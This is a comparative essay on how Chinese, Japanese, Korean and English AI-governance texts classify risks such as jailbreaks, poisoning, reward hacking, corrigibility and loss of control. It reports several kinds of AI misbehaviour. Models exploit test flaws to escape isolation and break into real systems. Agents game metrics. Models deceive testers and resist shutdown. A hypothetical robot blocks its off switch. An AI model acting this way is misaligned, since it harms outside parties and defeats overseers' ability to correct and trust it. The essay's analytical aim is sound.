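Jia and colleagues, most of whom work at Guangzhou University, sort risks by cause. 内生安全 (nèishēng ānquán, "inside-grown anquan") covers harm that comes from a model's own design, defects or unexpected behaviour, usually without outside malice. 应用安全 (yìngyòng ānquán, "application anquan") covers harm that an outside party causes by attacking or abusing the model. The English abstract calls the first "internal safety" and the second "application security", so it translates 安全 as "safety" when the harm comes from the model itself and as "security" when it comes from an attacker or abuser.

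They compare inside risks to a person's 体质 (tǐzhì, "constitution") and outside risks to 免疫力 (miǎnyìlì, "immunity"). The remedy for inside risks is 强基固本 (qiáng jī gù běn, "strengthen the base, secure the root"), and the remedy for outside risks is 御敌于外 (yù dí yú wài, "hold the enemy outside").

To build the classification, Jia and colleagues collected 523 cases from January 2021 to December 2024. Six language models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, filled in a standard card for each case, and human experts reviewed the cards on which the models disagreed. Grouping similar cards produced 28 types of risk. Ten types (255 cases) were classed as internal, and 18 types (268 cases) were placed under application security. Jailbreaks are in the second group, under 提示词操纵攻击 (tíshìcí cāozòng gōngjī, "prompt-manipulation attacks").

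Jia and colleagues change their definition of application security. At first they include mistaken use and changes in the environment, and say that the outside party may be a well-meaning user. When they later sort cases, they require 明确的攻击意图 (míngquè de gōngjī yìtú, "clear intent to attack"). A clerk who gives a contract chatbot the wrong contract and acts on the answer fits the first definition but not the second. The harm isn't really the model's fault either, so the clerk's mistake has no obvious place in the classification.

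CAICT also has a heading for 内生安全, but it puts jailbreaks there. They appear in a passage about attackers having gained an advantage over defenders, alongside contaminated training data, hallucinations and models that resist being shut down. CAICT's other technical heading, 衍生安全 (yǎnshēng ānquán, "derived anquan"), covers problems that come with wider use, such as emotional dependence on chatbots and biased hiring tools.

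Like CAICT, TC260 classes jailbreak attacks as 内生 risks. It released version 3.0 of its framework on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The official English text calls the framework's three classes of risk "inherent" (内生), "application" and "secondary". The inherent class includes 注入攻击 (zhùrù gōngjī, "injection attacks"), which covers attackers leading the model round its guardrails. Version 1.0 had already listed vulnerability to adversarial attacks as an inherent risk in 2024, as Geopolitechs reported, so Jia and colleagues were departing from an established classification when they submitted their article in June 2025.

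Jia and colleagues classify jailbreaks as attacks, based on who carries them out, while CAICT and TC260 treat them more like faults, based on where the weakness is.

| | Jia and colleagues | CAICT | TC260 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Application security | Inside | Inside, as injection attacks |
| Deliberately poisoned training data | Application security | Inside | Inside |
| Reward hacking | No entry | No entry | No entry among inside risks, but a similar case appears there |
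| Misalignment | No category | Mentioned, without a heading | Spread over several entries |

The heading alone is therefore poor evidence of whether a Chinese writer regards something as an attack, and the wording of the entry is a better guide. All three texts mention an attacker when they describe jailbreaks, whichever heading they use. When CAICT and TC260 describe a model that deceives its testers or refuses to shut down, they make the model the subject of the sentence and mention no attacker.

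### Training faults filed under attacks

Jia and colleagues classify training faults under attacks. Their sample card records a case in which users got ChatGPT to produce content it should have refused. They assign the case to application security because users triggered it on purpose. The card also lists three training faults: too little safety training data, a lack of training examples of this kind of attack, and a possible conflict between two aims of alignment, safety and following instructions. They add that the developer had not tested the model thoroughly enough against attack before release.

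*Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem* makes a similar argument, that jailbreaks succeed because training failed to capture the intended behaviour. A card with several fields can record both the attack and the fault, but the classification can record only one, because each case has to go under a single heading, and that heading determines the remedy.

The card's remedies include 安全微调 (ānquán wēitiáo, "safety fine-tuning"), further training to make the model safer, but the recommendations for prompt-manipulation attacks as a class omit it. For those attacks, Jia and colleagues recommend filters that analyse the meaning of a request, monitoring for unusual user behaviour, and tighter permissions for models that can take real actions. They recommend training in values for moderate bias in general-purpose chatbots, which they classify as an inside risk. A developer who followed the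 recommendations for each class would add better safeguards around a badly trained model but might never retrain it.

TC260 avoids this by giving the fault and the attack separate entries. The fault entry, 安全机制不可靠 (ānquán jīzhì bù kěkào, "unreliable safety mechanisms"), comes just before the one for injection attacks. Its first example is a model that has not learned safety rules because its 安全对齐 (ānquán duìqí, "safety alignment") was inadequate. It also covers the risk that people remove or weaken the safety mechanisms of open-source models. A reviewer can therefore record a jailbreak under injection attacks and the poor training that allowed it under unreliable safety mechanisms.

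CAICT is less tidy but reaches a similar result. It recommends alignment training during development and guardrails at deployment, but one of its example guardrails is itself a form of training. In that example, researchers at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore fine-tuned models to consider whether a request had a harmful purpose before answering it, so the model's own judgement serves as the guardrail.

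Classifying poisoned training data as an attack is easier to justify. Jia and colleagues put it under application security because somebody planted the bad examples, even though the damage ends up inside the model. If a developer had collected the same examples by accident, the model could behave identically, but the case would be classified as a fault. Investigators who have only the finished model may be unable to tell whether the examples were planted.

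### Scoring a fault as if it were an attack

Jia and colleagues grade both kinds of risk with a scoring method adapted from computer security, DREAD. The letters stand for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, each scored from 1 to 9. Two weighted sums then give the severity and likelihood of a risk:

severity = 0.6 × damage + 0.4 × affected users

likelihood = 0.4 × reproducibility + 0.4 × exploitability + 0.2 × discoverability

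Jia and colleagues' worked example is a fault with no attacker. Researchers asked a search engine's chatbot ten questions about each of 50 common prescription drugs. Only 54% of the 500 answers matched the scientific consensus, and experts judged that 22% could lead to serious harm or death. Jia and colleagues score damage and affected users at 9 each, so severity is 9. They score reproducibility at 7, exploitability at 8 and discoverability at 6, which gives a likelihood of 7.2, or "frequent", and an overall grade of high risk.

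Exploitability scores 8 because an ordinary patient could trigger the problem by asking a common question. The formula gives the patient the role a security engineer would expect an attacker to have, although it is the patient who may take the wrong dose.

Discoverability causes more trouble. An easily found weakness should score higher when the risk is an attack, since more attackers will find it. But a wrong answer about a drug is more dangerous when it is hard to spot, because the patient will believe it. If the errors were hidden well enough to score 1 for discoverability, likelihood would fall to 6.2 and the rating from "frequent" to "possible". The drug example would still be high risk because its severity is so great. Jia and colleagues seem to recognise the problem when they discuss hallucinations, saying that low discoverability helps to push severity up, but their formula for severity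 doesn't include discoverability.

### Where reward hacking and misalignment go

A coding agent that edits its own tests would count as an inside risk under Jia and colleagues' definition, which includes unexpected behaviour that arises without outside malice. None of their ten types of inside risk fits this behaviour well. The nearest is probably 能力越界 (nénglì yuèjiè, "capability overstepping its boundary"), in which a model takes on a task beyond its ability and gives a misleading answer without admitting its limits.

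The gap may come from how they gathered their material. Their cases end in December 2024, before coding agents were in wide use. The search terms they list for the research literature include "security", "safety", "attack" and "vulnerability", which will find plenty of papers on jailbreaks, but the list doesn't include "alignment" or "reward".

When CAICT recommends training chatbots with a reward model, it doesn't mention reward hacking, in which a chatbot learns to exploit the model's scores. It also recommends monitoring models' written reasoning and cites OpenAI's 2025 work on the subject. OpenAI's main examples were coding models that gamed their tests, but CAICT presents the method as a remedy for deception.

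TC260 comes closest to including reward hacking. It lists 行为偏离预期 (xíngwéi piānlí yùqī, "behaviour departing from expectations") as an inherent risk, in which a model breaks rules to complete a task, obtains permissions without authorisation or deceives its testers. A box beside the entry describes models that exploited flaws in the test environment to get out of isolation and broke into real systems outside it, all to get better test results. This was certainly task gaming, and possibly reward hacking in the strict sense.

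In this case a rendering such as 奖励黑客 ("reward hacker") would be partly right, because the model did break into somebody else's computers. TC260 treats the break-in as a fault in the model, but it would fit another entry nearly as well. That entry, listed under application risks, covers agents that form their own intention to attack while pursuing a legitimate goal, and then carry out a cyberattack. The box for that entry also mentions models that broke out of test environments. An "attack" in this framework can therefore be something a faulty model does to other people.

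None of the three classifications has a separate entry for misalignment. CAICT mentions 价值对齐失效 (jiàzhí duìqí shīxiào, "value-alignment failure") in its introduction as one of the systemic problems that go beyond traditional security holes, but gives it no heading in the detailed account of risks. Jia and colleagues treat value alignment mainly as a remedy for bias, but they also list alignment training among the processes through which a model develops inside risks.

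TC260 lists alignment problems under several entries. It classes inadequate safety alignment as an unreliable mechanism, false or biased training data that distorts 价值观对齐 (jiàzhíguān duìqí, "values alignment") as a data risk, and rule-breaking as unexpected behaviour. An agent that misunderstands what its user wants appears under application risks. In version 2.0, according to China Daily, value alignment was one of the principles for trustworthy AI in an addendum. It was therefore a goal for developers, and its absence was not a named risk.

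The framework isn't binding, but the way it divides risks could still affect companies. In CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng said regulators can use it as a 尺子 (chǐzi, "ruler") when they assess a company. A company that checked itself against the framework one entry at a time might fix its data, its safety training and its agents' permissions in three separate projects without asking whether one badly chosen reward had caused all the problems.

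*A Safety Risk Taxonomy of AI Systems Based on Decidability Theory*, from a Chinese computing journal, sorts risks by what people can prove, without separating attacks from faults. At the first level, people can prove a system safe before it runs. At the second, they can only discover afterwards that it was unsafe, and at the third, they can't be sure of discovering even that. The proposed controls, such as isolating a system, limiting its permissions and rolling back what it has done, could limit the damage whether a user or a reward caused the model to misbehave.

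English-language classifications also mix attacks with faults. The networking company Cisco maintains a list of AI threats organised by "objectives" and "techniques", meaning what an attacker wants and does. In Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk*, the second version of the list merges jailbreaks with prompt injection and adds an objective called "Agentic Autonomy Failures", for agents that widen their own permissions, replace their goals or "game the metric used to judge success". Gaming the metric is reward hacking, or something very like it, and listing it under an "objective" makes a failure sound like something an attacker intended.

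## Corrigibility, controllability and loss of control

Corrigibility is a model's disposition not to resist when the people responsible for it try to stop or change it. Controllability is the extent of their power to do so. In English, loss of control means that people have lost this power. The usual Chinese word, 失控 (shīkòng, "lose control"), also covers a machine that merely misbehaves, and this difference shows in how Chinese and American experts have defined the term.

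### A disposition and a power

Nate Soares and three colleagues defined corrigibility in a paper that MIRI announced in 2014 and published in 2015. They listed what a system should do to cooperate with correction. It should tolerate its programmers' attempts to change it or switch it off, and should not manipulate or deceive them. If a safety measure such as the off switch breaks, the system should repair it or at least tell the programmers. It should also preserve their ability to correct it, even when it builds new systems or modifies itself.

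A system can fall short of this without any fear of being switched off. Suppose a cleaning robot expects 10 points for working until evening and 1 point for shutting down properly at noon. Blocking the switch scores better. Soares and colleagues examined a remedy called utility indifference, which pays the robot extra when somebody presses the switch. If U_N is the score for normal work and U_S the score for shutting down, the extra payment is

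f = E(U_N | nobody presses the switch) − E(U_S | somebody presses it),

where E is the average score the robot expects. Here f is 10 − 1 = 9, so the robot expects 10 points either way and gains nothing by guarding the switch. But it also gains nothing by repairing a broken switch, which is one of the things a corrigible system should do. Soares and colleagues left the problem open.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) gives a method for turning nearly any goal into a corrigible one without a loss of performance. The method starts from the reward an agent predicts it would get if it could prevent updates without penalty. The paper defines a goal as corrigible if it allows changes that people request "through designated channels", so a system could satisfy this definition and still ignore requests from an unauthorized person.

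Controllability has an older meaning in engineering. A system is controllable if suitable inputs can move it from any state to any other in a finite time. This definition covers the inputs and how the system responds to them, but not whether the system objects to being controlled.

Controllability is a power people have over a system, and corrigibility is a disposition of the system itself, so either can exist without the other. A model that would copy itself to another server if it could, but runs on a computer with no network connection, is controllable but not corrigible. A space probe that would obey any command is corrigible, but nobody can control it while its radio is broken.

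Corrigibility and controllability are still related. Carey and Everitt present corrigibility, a disposition of the system, as one proposal for how people can stay in control of advanced AI. They define a variant, "shutdown instructability", and show that it implies appropriate shutdown behaviour, preserves people's autonomy and avoids harm to the user.

### Corrigibility inside 可控性

The Peking University survey by Ji and colleagues translates corrigibility as 可纠正性 (kějiūzhèngxìng, "able-to-correct-ness"). A gloss in brackets, citing Soares and colleagues, explains that a corrigible system does not resist being shut down or having its goals modified during deployment. The survey places the term under 可控性 (kěkòngxìng, "controllability"), one of its four goals for an aligned system.

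Ji and colleagues divide research on controllability into two main parts: how people can supervise systems during training when they may be unable to judge the systems' work, and corrigibility during deployment.

Carey and Everitt relate the two ideas in much the same way in English, so the arrangement is not unique to Chinese. Still, it means that a reader who knows only the four goals may think of an off switch when they see "controllability". A company could install a working off switch without checking whether its model would try to disable it.

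The word 可纠正性 doesn't prevent this misunderstanding. The pattern 可…性 normally means that somebody can do something to a thing, which is close to controllability. A spreadsheet is 可纠正 in this everyday sense if its owner can fix a wrong figure. The English ending *-ible* works the same way, so in both languages a newcomer learns about the disposition not to resist correction only from a definition. The survey expresses this disposition as 不抵制 (bù dǐzhì, "not resist"), using a verb that also means to boycott a product.

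纠正 also implies that something is wrong. A teacher can 纠正 a pupil's pronunciation, or a physiotherapist a patient's posture. The gloss uses a more neutral word for changing a system's goals, 修改 (xiūgǎi, "revise"), which could equally describe a change for the worse.

English speakers have argued about corrigibility too. *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* responds to the complaint that safety researchers would object whatever a model did, because they would call a model that resists changes to its values dangerous and one that doesn't "easily turned evil". It defines corrigibility as a tendency to let humans change an AI's values, without requiring the change to be an improvement. "Corrigible" and 可纠正性 both imply correcting an error, which makes the idea sound safer than this definition does.

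Ji and colleagues describe a similar disposition elsewhere without using the term. In their account of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a system that is unsure of its true goal tends to 听从 (tīngcóng, "listen and follow") people's opinions. The training is supposed to produce this disposition, so the survey contains the idea of a system that accepts correction, though the name for it appears under another heading.

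The survey also makes a mistake when it discusses power-seeking, which an uncorrected system might do. In one place, Ji and colleagues correctly write 权力寻求 (quánlì xúnqiú, "power-seeking"), but in another they write 权利寻求, which has the same pronunciation but means "rights-seeking".

### Words available in Japanese and Korean

A Japanese translator could write corrigibility as 修正可能性 (shūsei kanōsei, "revision possibility"). But 可能性 is also the ordinary word for likelihood, and companies use 修正 when they revise a profit forecast, so an investor might think the phrase means that a revision is likely. Replacing 修正 with 矯正 (kyōsei, "straightening") would bring to mind dental braces and prisons. The transliteration コリジビリティ (korijibiriti) avoids these associations, but readers who don't know the English word wouldn't understand it.

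The Korean choices are similar. 수정 가능성 (sujeong ganeungseong, "revision possibility") could describe a document that someone may still edit. In 교정 가능성 (gyojeong ganeungseong, "correction possibility"), the word gyojeong is also used for orthodontics, the prison system and, with different Chinese roots, proofreading. The prison association resembles the English one, because "incorrigible" is much more familiar than "corrigible" and often describes offenders. It is unclear whether either language has an established translation.

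Engineers already use 可制御性 (kaseigyosei) in Japanese and 가제어성 (gajeeoseong) in Korean for controllability, both literally "able-to-control-ness". Outside engineering, Korean has two common words for control. 제어 (jeeo) suggests operating a machine, while 통제 (tongje) suggests authority, as when police close a road or a government controls the press. A headline about AI 통제 could therefore be about restraining a model or regulating the companies that make it. In Japanese, 統制 (tōsei), which has the same roots as 통제, is associated with wartime economic controls, and 制御 (seigyo) is more natural for a machine.

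"Loss of control" can be translated as 制御喪失 (seigyo sōshitsu, "control loss") in Japanese and 통제 상실 (tongje sangsil, "control loss") in Korean. Like the English phrase, neither term specifies who has lost control of what. 制御不能 (seigyo funō) and 통제 불능 (tongje bulleung), both "control-impossible", describe the thing that people can no longer control. 暴走 (bōsō) and 폭주 (pokju), both "violent running", are more vivid, but they suit visible, violent failures better than a system quietly hiding a copy of itself.

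### Who loses control in 失控

The subject of the Chinese verb 失控 (shīkòng, "lose control") is normally whatever has gone out of control. A Chinese report of a car crash may begin 汽车失控 (qìchē shīkòng, "the car lost control"), where an English reporter would more often write that the driver lost control of the car. The verb also applies to people, as in 情绪失控 (qíngxù shīkòng, "emotions lose control"), which describes somebody who breaks down or flies into a rage. 人工智能失控 (réngōng zhìnéng shīkòng, "AI loses control") therefore draws attention to the machine's behaviour, whereas the English "loss of control" more readily suggests people losing control they once had.

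Chinese can make people the subject with a longer phrase. *国际人工智能安全报告*, the official Chinese translation of the International AI Safety Report's 2025 executive summary, refers to the risk that 社会对通用型人工智能失去控制 (shèhuì duì tōngyòngxíng réngōng zhìnéng shīqù kòngzhì, "society loses control over general-purpose AI"). Later it uses 失控 alone, but defines it as a hypothetical future scenario in which one or more systems begin to escape anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it.

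The last condition makes the definition narrow. It excludes a misbehaving system that its operators could restart in ten minutes, because they would have a clear way to regain control. The translation classes loss of control (失控) as one of the 故障风险 (gùzhàng fēngxiǎn, "malfunction risks"), alongside unreliability and bias, and most malfunctions are milder than loss of control.

### What the two glossaries count as loss of control

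The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have held unofficial talks on AI and national security since October 2019. Each team of experts writes its own glossary so that the other can see what it means by its terms. Brookings (2024) publishes the American glossary and states that none of its definitions is official.

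Xu (2025) reports in *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use* that Colin Kahl, who leads the American team, called the result a shared glossary. Dong Ting of Tsinghua described it more accurately, saying that the aim was to understand "why we define things differently" as well as to agree.

At a meeting in Munich in February 2025, the teams proposed 20 terms related to AI risk and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Brookings added nine terms to its glossary that March and one more on 20 January 2026. The 2026 term was apparently "loss of control", since Tsinghua CISS released its own entry on 失控 the same day.

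The Brookings entry defines loss of control as a context in which people "are unable to direct or oversee an AI system". It adds that this may result from the system's misalignment or its capability for deception, self-improvement and self-replication. The word "including" in the entry leaves room for other causes, such as an operator losing the password.

In the Chinese entry, the military-law scholar Li Qiang begins with the everyday meaning of 失控, which has two dimensions. In one, a thing stops working according to set rules or people's wishes. In the other, people lose their ability to operate and manage it. Either is enough under the definition that Tsinghua CISS proposes for AI, which counts a system as out of control if it does not run according to the goals people intended, or if people cannot effectively supervise it and intervene.

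The word "or" makes the Chinese definition much broader than the American one:

| Case | Brookings | Tsinghua CISS |
|---|---|---|
| A warehouse robot keeps stacking boxes in the wrong aisle but stops when told | No | Yes, because it isn't pursuing the intended goal |
| A program runs a power grid as intended, but its operators can't override it | Yes | Yes, because people can't intervene |
| A model copies itself to hidden servers and pursues a goal of its own | Yes | Yes, for both reasons |

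Under the American definition, misalignment can cause loss of control. Under the first half of the Chinese definition, misalignment itself counts as loss of control, even if someone can stop it by pressing a button. A count of 失控 (loss of control) incidents based on that half could include every chatbot that gives bad advice, which would make catastrophes seem common or the term seem trivial.

The second half of the Chinese definition is very close to the American entry. The experts seem to agree on the dangerous case but differ on whether the term also covers ordinary failures. That difference matches the everyday use of 失控, but one author's definition isn't enough evidence that Chinese specialists generally think this way.

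Li's entry, dated 28 December 2025, states in Chinese that 中文文献 (Zhōngwén wénxiàn, "Chinese-language literature") contains no definition of 失控 for AI. Its English version says there is no *established* definition, which is easier to defend. The translated safety report had defined the word in Chinese eleven months earlier, so the Chinese sentence is true only if translations don't count as 中文文献.

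One of two narrower kinds of 失控 is 行为失控 (xíngwéi shīkòng, "behavioural loss of control"), which a white paper on AI agents describes as an agent leaving its preset course, with unpredictable physical consequences. One cause is "objective-function misalignment" in the English and 目标函数失配 (mùbiāo hánshù shīpèi, "objective-function mismatch") in the Chinese. 失配 is an engineering term for parts that don't suit each other, such as a badly matched amplifier and loudspeaker. The Chinese term doesn't contain 对齐 (duìqí), the word for alignment, so it lacks the link to alignment research that "misalignment" has in English.

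The other kind comes from the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 and concerns 失控 of knowledge and capabilities related to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The concern is that extremists could use an AI system to learn how to make such weapons, so that existing controls on them stop working. In this case the knowledge is out of control, but the system may be doing exactly what its user asks. An English-speaking specialist would probably call this misuse or proliferation. The Brookings definition would not cover it if operators could still supervise the system and shut it down.

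Li also suggests borrowing two tests from international law that courts use to decide whether a state is responsible for what an armed group does, with an AI system taking the place of the armed group. A state has "overall control" of a group if it helps to organise, coordinate or plan the group's military actions as well as funding, training or equipping it. "Effective control" requires proof that the state directly ordered the particular acts.

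The analogy works better for responsibility than for safety. People use AI agents to avoid ordering every step, so most agents would fail the test of effective control in ordinary use. A company that trained an agent and planned its work would have overall control, even if the agent would resist being switched off. Neither test covers what the agent would do if its owner changed their mind.

### Controllability in the glossaries

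The American team defines AI controllability as the ability to understand, regulate and manage an AI system's decision-making process and output. It puts switching the system off under a separate entry, "AI governability", whose wording comes from the US Defense Department's ethical principles for AI. This covers designing systems to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and being able to "disengage or deactivate" a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways.

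Ji and colleagues use 可控性 to cover both supervision and not resisting shutdown. The standard English translation is "controllability", but an American reader who looks that word up in the Brookings glossary will find nothing about shutdown. To approximate the Chinese term, the reader would have to combine two entries, neither of which explicitly covers whether the system would accept being shut down.

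Tsinghua CISS explains control as requiring a clear and accurate assessment of a thing and the ability to 修正 (xiūzhèng, "correct" or "revise") the process. Correction is therefore part of the meaning of control, but the controller does the correcting, and the thing under control only responds.

The same entry also applies controllability to text. It quotes Framework 2.0 on 安全护栏 (ānquán hùlán, "safety guardrails"), which check a model's inputs and outputs to guarantee the controllability (可控性), compliance and safety of generated content. In this sense, a filter that deletes a forbidden sentence makes the content more controllable, even though it would not stop a model from copying itself.

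可控 was already familiar from politics. CAICT's *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024) notes that Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for AI to become more safe, reliable, controllable and fair. Chinese industrial policy also uses 自主可控 (zìzhǔ kěkòng, "independent and controllable") for technology that foreign suppliers can't cut off. An official who praises a 可控 AI system may therefore mean that its operators can stop it, that its output is acceptable, or that it runs on Chinese chips.

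English speakers use "out of control" broadly as well. The Brookings glossary has an entry for an "out of control AI-powered military crisis", which can arise when governments no longer know which of their own actions will escalate a conflict. The weapons might be working perfectly during such a crisis. According to another entry, "meaningful human control" of weapons requires informed decisions, enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful, and proper testing and training. Except for the design and testing of the weapon, all of this concerns what people know and do.

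### Framework 2.0 in two languages

Tsinghua CISS quotes from both language versions of Framework 2.0, and the English quotations are inconsistent in how they translate 失控 and related phrases:

| Chinese | Literal gloss | English quoted by Tsinghua CISS |
|---|---|---|
| 脱离人类控制 (tuōlí rénlèi kòngzhì) | "break away from human control" | "loss of human control" |
| 失控风险 (shīkòng fēngxiǎn) | "lose-control risks" | "uncontrolled risks" |
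| 人工智能失控事件 (réngōng zhìnéng shīkòng shìjiàn) | "AI-loses-control incidents" | "incidents where AI loses control" |
| 潜在技术失控风险 (qiánzài jìshù shīkòng fēngxiǎn) | "potential technical lose-control risk" | "a potential risk of loss of control" |

The first phrase comes from the heading of a passage on AI becoming self-aware. In the Chinese, the AI system breaks away, while the English noun "loss" doesn't specify who did what. The third phrase, "AI loses control", follows Chinese grammar too closely. In English, it would normally mean that the AI system had been in charge of something.

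The second is the most misleading, because an "uncontrolled risk" is any risk that nobody is managing. The Chinese term refers specifically to the risk of AI getting out of control and threatening humanity's survival and development. A China Daily article by Jiang uses "runaway risks", which is much closer.

All of these differences could come from hurried translation, but one affects what developers are expected to do. The Chinese version says that developers regularly test whether a model may bring a risk of technical loss of control, while the English version says that they "will be required" to, even though the framework is not binding, as Sheehan and Singer note.

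The passage on self-awareness is also more confident in English. The Chinese text says that a sudden leap in AI's intelligence cannot be ruled out, and that AI might then acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and compete with humans for control. In Tsinghua CISS's quotation, AI "may undergo" such a leap. Jiang's version, "it cannot be excluded", is as cautious as the original. The English also drops the quotation marks around 自我意识 (zìwǒ yìshí, "self-awareness") in the Chinese heading, which were perhaps meant to avoid claiming that a machine could literally be self-aware.

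The wording in the two languages matches more closely for the new principle, 可信应用、防范失控 (kěxìn yìngyòng, fángfàn shīkòng, "trustworthy application, guarding against loss of control"). It calls for basic rules for trustworthy AI that cover technical safeguards, 价值对齐 (jiàzhí duìqí, "value alignment") and cooperation in governance. The purpose is to keep AI development safe, reliable and controllable and to keep AI always under human control.

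According to Jiang, Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called the framework a "major leap" because its core aim had changed from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. The principle of preventing loss of control, which TC260 added in 2025, supports this view. However, Geopolitechs notes that version 1.0, from 2024, had already mentioned the danger of AI developing self-awareness beyond human control.

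### Whether a system that accepts correction survives

In the framework's most direct remedies, people control the system from outside. Geopolitechs lists kill switches among the technical measures and a way to restore an earlier version among the measures for research and development. Jiang reports that the addendum on trustworthy AI requires ultimate human control.

These measures are useful whether or not a system is corrigible, but they are more reliable if it is. A system that scores better by staying on has a reason to disable its kill switch, as in the cleaning robot example. Restoring last month's version won't affect a copy the system has already placed on someone else's computer, and Framework 2.0 lists self-replication as a danger.

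Value alignment is the part of the principle closest to a disposition, but it is a different disposition from corrigibility, and developers who want both have to train for both. Suppose a hospital's scheduling system cares about patients exactly as its designers hoped, and it predicts that an update will lengthen waiting times. Its good values give it a reason to resist the update. A corrigible system would let the engineers go ahead, even if the update really was a mistake.

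TC260 recognised the opposite of corrigibility as a danger, since its framework describes systems that compete with humans for control, and such systems won't accept correction. But the principle it wrote in response refers to human control and value alignment. The extracts quoted in Tsinghua CISS's entry don't include 可纠正性 (corrigibility), though the idea could appear elsewhere in the framework under that name or another.

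SESEC reports that the framework also grades risks on five levels, from low to extremely serious, based on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. Two equally intelligent systems used in the same setting and equally widely would get the same grade on these criteria, even if only one resisted being switched off.

### The intergovernmental dialogue

In May 2026, the Chinese and American heads of state met in Beijing and agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also calls this a resumption, because officials from the two countries had held a first meeting in Geneva in May 2024. In November 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that nuclear weapons should always be under human control.

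Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua CISS, lists loss of control over advanced AI among the technical risks that both countries face, along with models that people can't interpret and models that make things up. Sun argues that working on shared risks could help the two governments see each other as "co-risk bearers" as well as competitors. Loss of control is by far the most serious of the three under the Brookings definition, but Tsinghua CISS's definition may already cover a model that makes things up, because such a model isn't doing what people intended.

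The difference would matter most in an emergency. Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, wants better channels between the two countries for communicating about major AI incidents, and warns that governments may find it hard to tell a technical malfunction from a deliberate attack. Suppose a Chinese official reported a 失控 incident involving naval drones, meaning that the drones had left their planned route and their operators had since recalled them. If the interpreter said "loss of control", an American official who relied on the Brookings glossary would think nobody could stop the drones.

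## The wording of Japanese and Korean laws and official guidance

Japanese and Korean AI laws deal mainly with how people use AI and whom it harms, and much less with the systems' own goals. Japan's official guidelines for businesses mention alignment, but only as a step in training a model. The guidelines have no term for reward hacking, although Japanese researchers could supply one.

### Japan's AI act

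Japan's AI promotion act of June 2025 uses almost none of the vocabulary of safety. The word 安全 (anzen, "safety") appears only as part of 安全保障 (anzen hoshō), the term for national security.

The act's own standard is 適正 (tekisei, "fitting and correct"), the word used in 適正価格 (tekisei kakaku, "fair price"). Judging whether a use of AI is appropriate requires an outside standard, just as judging whether a price is fair requires knowing the market. The act leaves that standard to guidelines, which Article 13, 適正性の確保 (tekiseisei no kakuho, "Ensuring Appropriateness"), requires the government to draw up in line with international norms.

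Article 3 attributes the danger to people's conduct. It warns of harm when people develop or use AI for 不正な目的 (fusei na mokuteki, "wrongful purposes") or by 不適切な方法 (futekisetsu na hōhō, "unsuitable methods"), and gives crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement as examples. Suppose a photographer asks an AI agent to free up space on a hard disk, and it deletes a client's wedding pictures. The photographer's purpose was not wrongful, and the method was unsuitable only if someone was careless, such as by giving the agent more permissions than it needed.

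The English version differs from the Japanese in two small ways. It translates two different words, 不適切 and 適正, as a word and its negative, in "inappropriate methods" and "appropriate implementation". Article 16 also requires the government to analyse cases in which such research or use infringed people's rights. The English wording for the link between the two is "due to", while the Japanese 伴って (tomonatte, "accompanying") implies a looser connection.

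The government also published its summary of the act in both languages. The Japanese summary gives public 不安 (fuan, "unease") as one reason for the law, while the Cabinet Office's English version uses "concerned". The Japanese also mentions existing criminal law (刑法, keihō), where the English has only "existing laws". Criminal law is well suited to dealing with people who misuse AI, but it helps little when nobody intended harm.

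According to the newsletter *日本のAI法制* (One Asia Lawyers Group, 2026), only one of the act's 28 articles effectively addresses companies, and none contains a penalty. That article, Article 7, requires companies to cooperate with government measures and encourages them to use AI actively. Two non-binding documents set out more detailed expectations: a guideline on appropriateness from December 2025 and the AI Guidelines for Business, which reached version 1.2 in March 2026. In its second AI plan, adopted on 14 July 2026, the cabinet promises 能動的かつ不断の見直し (nōdōteki katsu fudan no minaoshi, "active and constant review") of the whole system, so the wording may soon change.

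### Safety, security and peace of mind

Unlike the act, the *AI Guidelines for Business* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry have separate principles for safety and security. The English text is a provisional translation that refers readers to the Japanese original for accuracy.

The safety principle, 安全性 (anzensei, "safety"), concerns harm to people and the environment. The security principle, セキュリティ確保 (sekyuriti kakuho, "ensuring security"), concerns unauthorised manipulation that changes or stops an AI system. Bloomfield and Rushby draw a similar distinction between harm a system does and harm done to it. The ministries also keep this distinction when they cite the British guidelines on secure AI development, translating "secure" as セキュアな (sekyua na), where the Chinese translation has 安全.

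The Japanese and English versions of the safety principle differ on mental harm. In the Japanese version, businesses *should* avoid harming people's lives, bodies and property, and it is *important* that they avoid harming minds (精神, seishin) and the environment. The English version lists minds with lives, bodies and property. It therefore sets a firmer expectation that a company will, for example, keep its companion chatbot from deepening a lonely user's depression.

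"Secure" in the English text is a less reliable sign that a passage is about security than セキュリティ is in the Japanese. The recurring phrase "safe and secure" translates 安全安心 (anzen anshin, "safety and peace of mind"), which Japanese officials and advertisers use about everything from food to neighbourhoods. 安心 is a feeling, and a friendly bank chatbot could give it to customers while leaking their account numbers. In another passage, the translators rendered 安心感 (anshinkan, "feeling of ease") as "sense of safety", so both "secure" and "safety" can stand for 安心.

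### An institute with an English name in katakana

Japan's AI safety institute is called AIセーフティ・インスティテュート (AI sēfuti insutityūto), a transliteration of its English name. The government set it up in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency. A footnote in the guidelines uses セーフティ in the institute's name and in the titles of its evaluation guide and testing tool, but 安全性 to describe its work, such as finding ways to evaluate the safety of AI.

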